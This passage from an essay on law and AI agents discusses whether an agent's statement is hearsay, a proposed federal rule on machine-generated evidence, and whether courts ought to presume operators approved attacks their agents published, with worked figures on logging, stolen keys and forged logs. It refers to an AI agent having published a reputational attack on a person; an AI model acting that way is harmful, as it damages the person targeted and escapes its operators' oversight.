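Suppose the shop's owner offers the agent's statement that "nobody told me to post this" as evidence in an American court. The hearsay rule restricts the use of statements made outside court, largely because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made them. But the federal rule applies only to statements by a person. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), an appeals court held that a marker Google Earth had automatically placed on a map wasn't hearsay, because no person had made the assertion.

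By that logic, an agent's statement might avoid the hearsay rule, even if it is less reliable than human statements the rule excludes. The owner would still have to authenticate it, which for the output of a process can mean showing that the process produces accurate results. A measured likelihood ratio would help show this. An order the owner had typed would be easier to use, since courts generally admit a party's own words against that party.

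In August 2025, federal rule-makers published a proposed Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence. Such evidence, if offered without an expert witness, would have to pass the same reliability test as an expert's testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods. The rule-makers took comments until February 2026. The rule isn't in force, and under the usual timetable it couldn't take effect before December 2027.

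Even then, the rule might not cover an agent's account of its supervision. It would apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if a human gave it, and any eyewitness could say "the mechanic approved the post." The rule would more likely cover an AI's conclusion, from analyzing thousands of log entries, that nobody had ordered the post.

### Making the operator prove it

In an ordinary civil case, the person who claims harm has to prove it. To show that MJ Rathbun's operator ordered the attack, Shambaugh would need messages that the operator controls. Under this rule, an operator may be better off not keeping a log. It may seem fairer for courts to presume that operators approved what their agents published unless they can show otherwise, since an operator decides whether to keep a log, can keep one cheaply, and can release it if it helps their case.

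Existing law only partly addresses missing records. American federal courts can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them, so an operator who never kept a log may avoid this presumption. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If a manufacturer doesn't obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the directive doesn't cover damage to reputation, and it is aimed at manufacturers rather than the people who run agents. A separate proposal would have eased the burden of proof in claims about AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

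The presumption would work better if most operators kept logs. Suppose that 20 of 100 accused operators ordered an attack and would never release their logs, while the other 80 would release any logs they had. If 30% of those 80 had logs, 56 would have nothing to release, and 20 of the 76 silent operators (26%) would be guilty. If 90% had logs, 8 would have nothing to release, and 20 of the 28 silent operators (71%) would be guilty. A court that introduced the presumption before logging was common would mostly blame people who had given no order.

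Hobbyists are the most likely to be wrongly blamed, because they may not know what records their software saves or may lose those records when a laptop breaks. OpenClaw already stores conversations on the operator's machine, so the law could require hobbyists to keep only what the harness saves by default. Even 71% is far too low for a criminal conviction, so the presumption would be defensible only in claims for compensation.

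Stolen accounts are a harder problem. In October 2026, an attacker broke into Railway, the provider PocketOS had used, and decrypted stored secrets from up to 1.85% of customers' workspaces, or about 100,000 (Railway, *Incident Report*, 2026). *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) notes that some developers then reported unexpected use of their OpenAI and Anthropic keys. If a thief ran an agent on a stolen key, the model provider's logs would point to the key's owner, who would have no record of the conversation. The owner could use Railway's announcement to rebut the presumption, but many thefts go unnoticed. Security controls detected only 11 of the 59 incidents in Vogel's count.

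People could also use the presumption to pry into operators' lives. To prove they gave no order, operators might have to hand over every message they sent their agent, including messages about their health or their customers. Anyone who wanted to read those messages could make an accusation to get them. A court could limit this by having a neutral expert examine the log.

Finally, operators would have a reason to produce records that look good. If half of the 20 guilty operators in the example forged a clean log, and 90% of the 80 innocent ones had a real one, 10 of the 82 clean logs would be false. Without forging anything, a company could also pay someone to click "approve" all day and then blame that person when something went wrong, which is a version of the illusion of control that Gaube and colleagues warn about. A court would have to ask whether that person had ever rejected an action.
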